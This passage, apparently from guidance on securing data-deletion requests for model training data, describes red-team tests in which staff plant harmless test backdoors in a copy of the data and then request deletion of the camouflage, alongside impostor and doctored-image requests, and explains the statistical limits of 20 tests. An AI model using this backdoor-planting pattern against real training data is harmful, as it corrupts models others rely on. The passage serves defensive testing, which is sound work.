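An operator can test the whole procedure by attacking it. Staff use several accounts to plant harmless test backdoors in a separate copy of the training data, and later request deletion of the camouflage. Other staged requests can contain altered pictures, come from impostors, or name the genuine records most harmful to delete. The people who process the requests shouldn't know which ones are staged. Mixing in ordinary requests shows how often the controls delay honest people.

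A small number of tests can't rule out a fairly high failure rate. If the service stops all 20 independent staged attacks, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to attacks like the ones the staff tried.
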